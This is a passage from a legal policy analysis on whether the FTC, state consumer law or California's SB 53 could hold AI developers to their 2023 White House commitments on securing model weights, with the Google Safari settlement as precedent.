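The FTC has used this power against companies that misstated their compliance with voluntary rules. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser, after a complaint that alleged, in part, that Google had misrepresented how it followed an advertising industry code. The argument for treating the White House commitments the same way is that the companies announced them publicly, several repeated them on their own websites, and customers might reasonably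 prefer a developer that takes security seriously. For example, a hospital that had paid to customise a model with its own records would have particular reason to care who could copy the weights.

The case would be much harder to win than the Google one. The FTC would have to show that a promise made at the White House was also a claim to customers, and that it affected their choices. Most people who use a chatbot have never heard of model weights, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't normally get users' conversations. The company would also argue that words like "robust" and "appropriately secure" are too vague to be false. It could add that the scope clause didn't cover the model, or that the promise had expired.

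The FTC's case also depends on whether the company still makes the claim. Suppose a company promised in 2023 that only staff who needed the model weights would have access to them, and a leaked list shows in 2026 that 3,000 of its 4,000 employees can copy them. If the company still says on its website that it limits access, the FTC can argue that it is misleading customers now. If the company deleted the statement in 2024, the FTC may have to prove that the company never meant to keep its promise, or that it misled customers while the statement was up, because breaking a promise isn't automatically deception. Plain statements about the present, such as xAI's claim that it "has implemented" security against thieves who don't work for a state, are therefore easier to challenge than promises about the future.

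The FTC could demand access logs that outsiders never see, but it would first need a reason to investigate. It may also be unwilling to. The 2025 action plan in AGORA's collection called for a review of the FTC's existing investigations to make sure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI in September 2026, Duball noted that he left out the FTC. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order about future conduct rather than a fine. Google had to pay in 2012 because it was already under such an order.

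Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. They and state attorneys general can sue under state consumer laws, but California's main unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. A customer whose chatbot kept working normally after a theft would struggle to show such a loss.

SB 53 offers California's attorney general a more direct route. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general doesn't have to show that any customer relied on the statement. This rule doesn't enforce the 2023 promise itself, but a company would make the promise enforceable by copying it into its framework.
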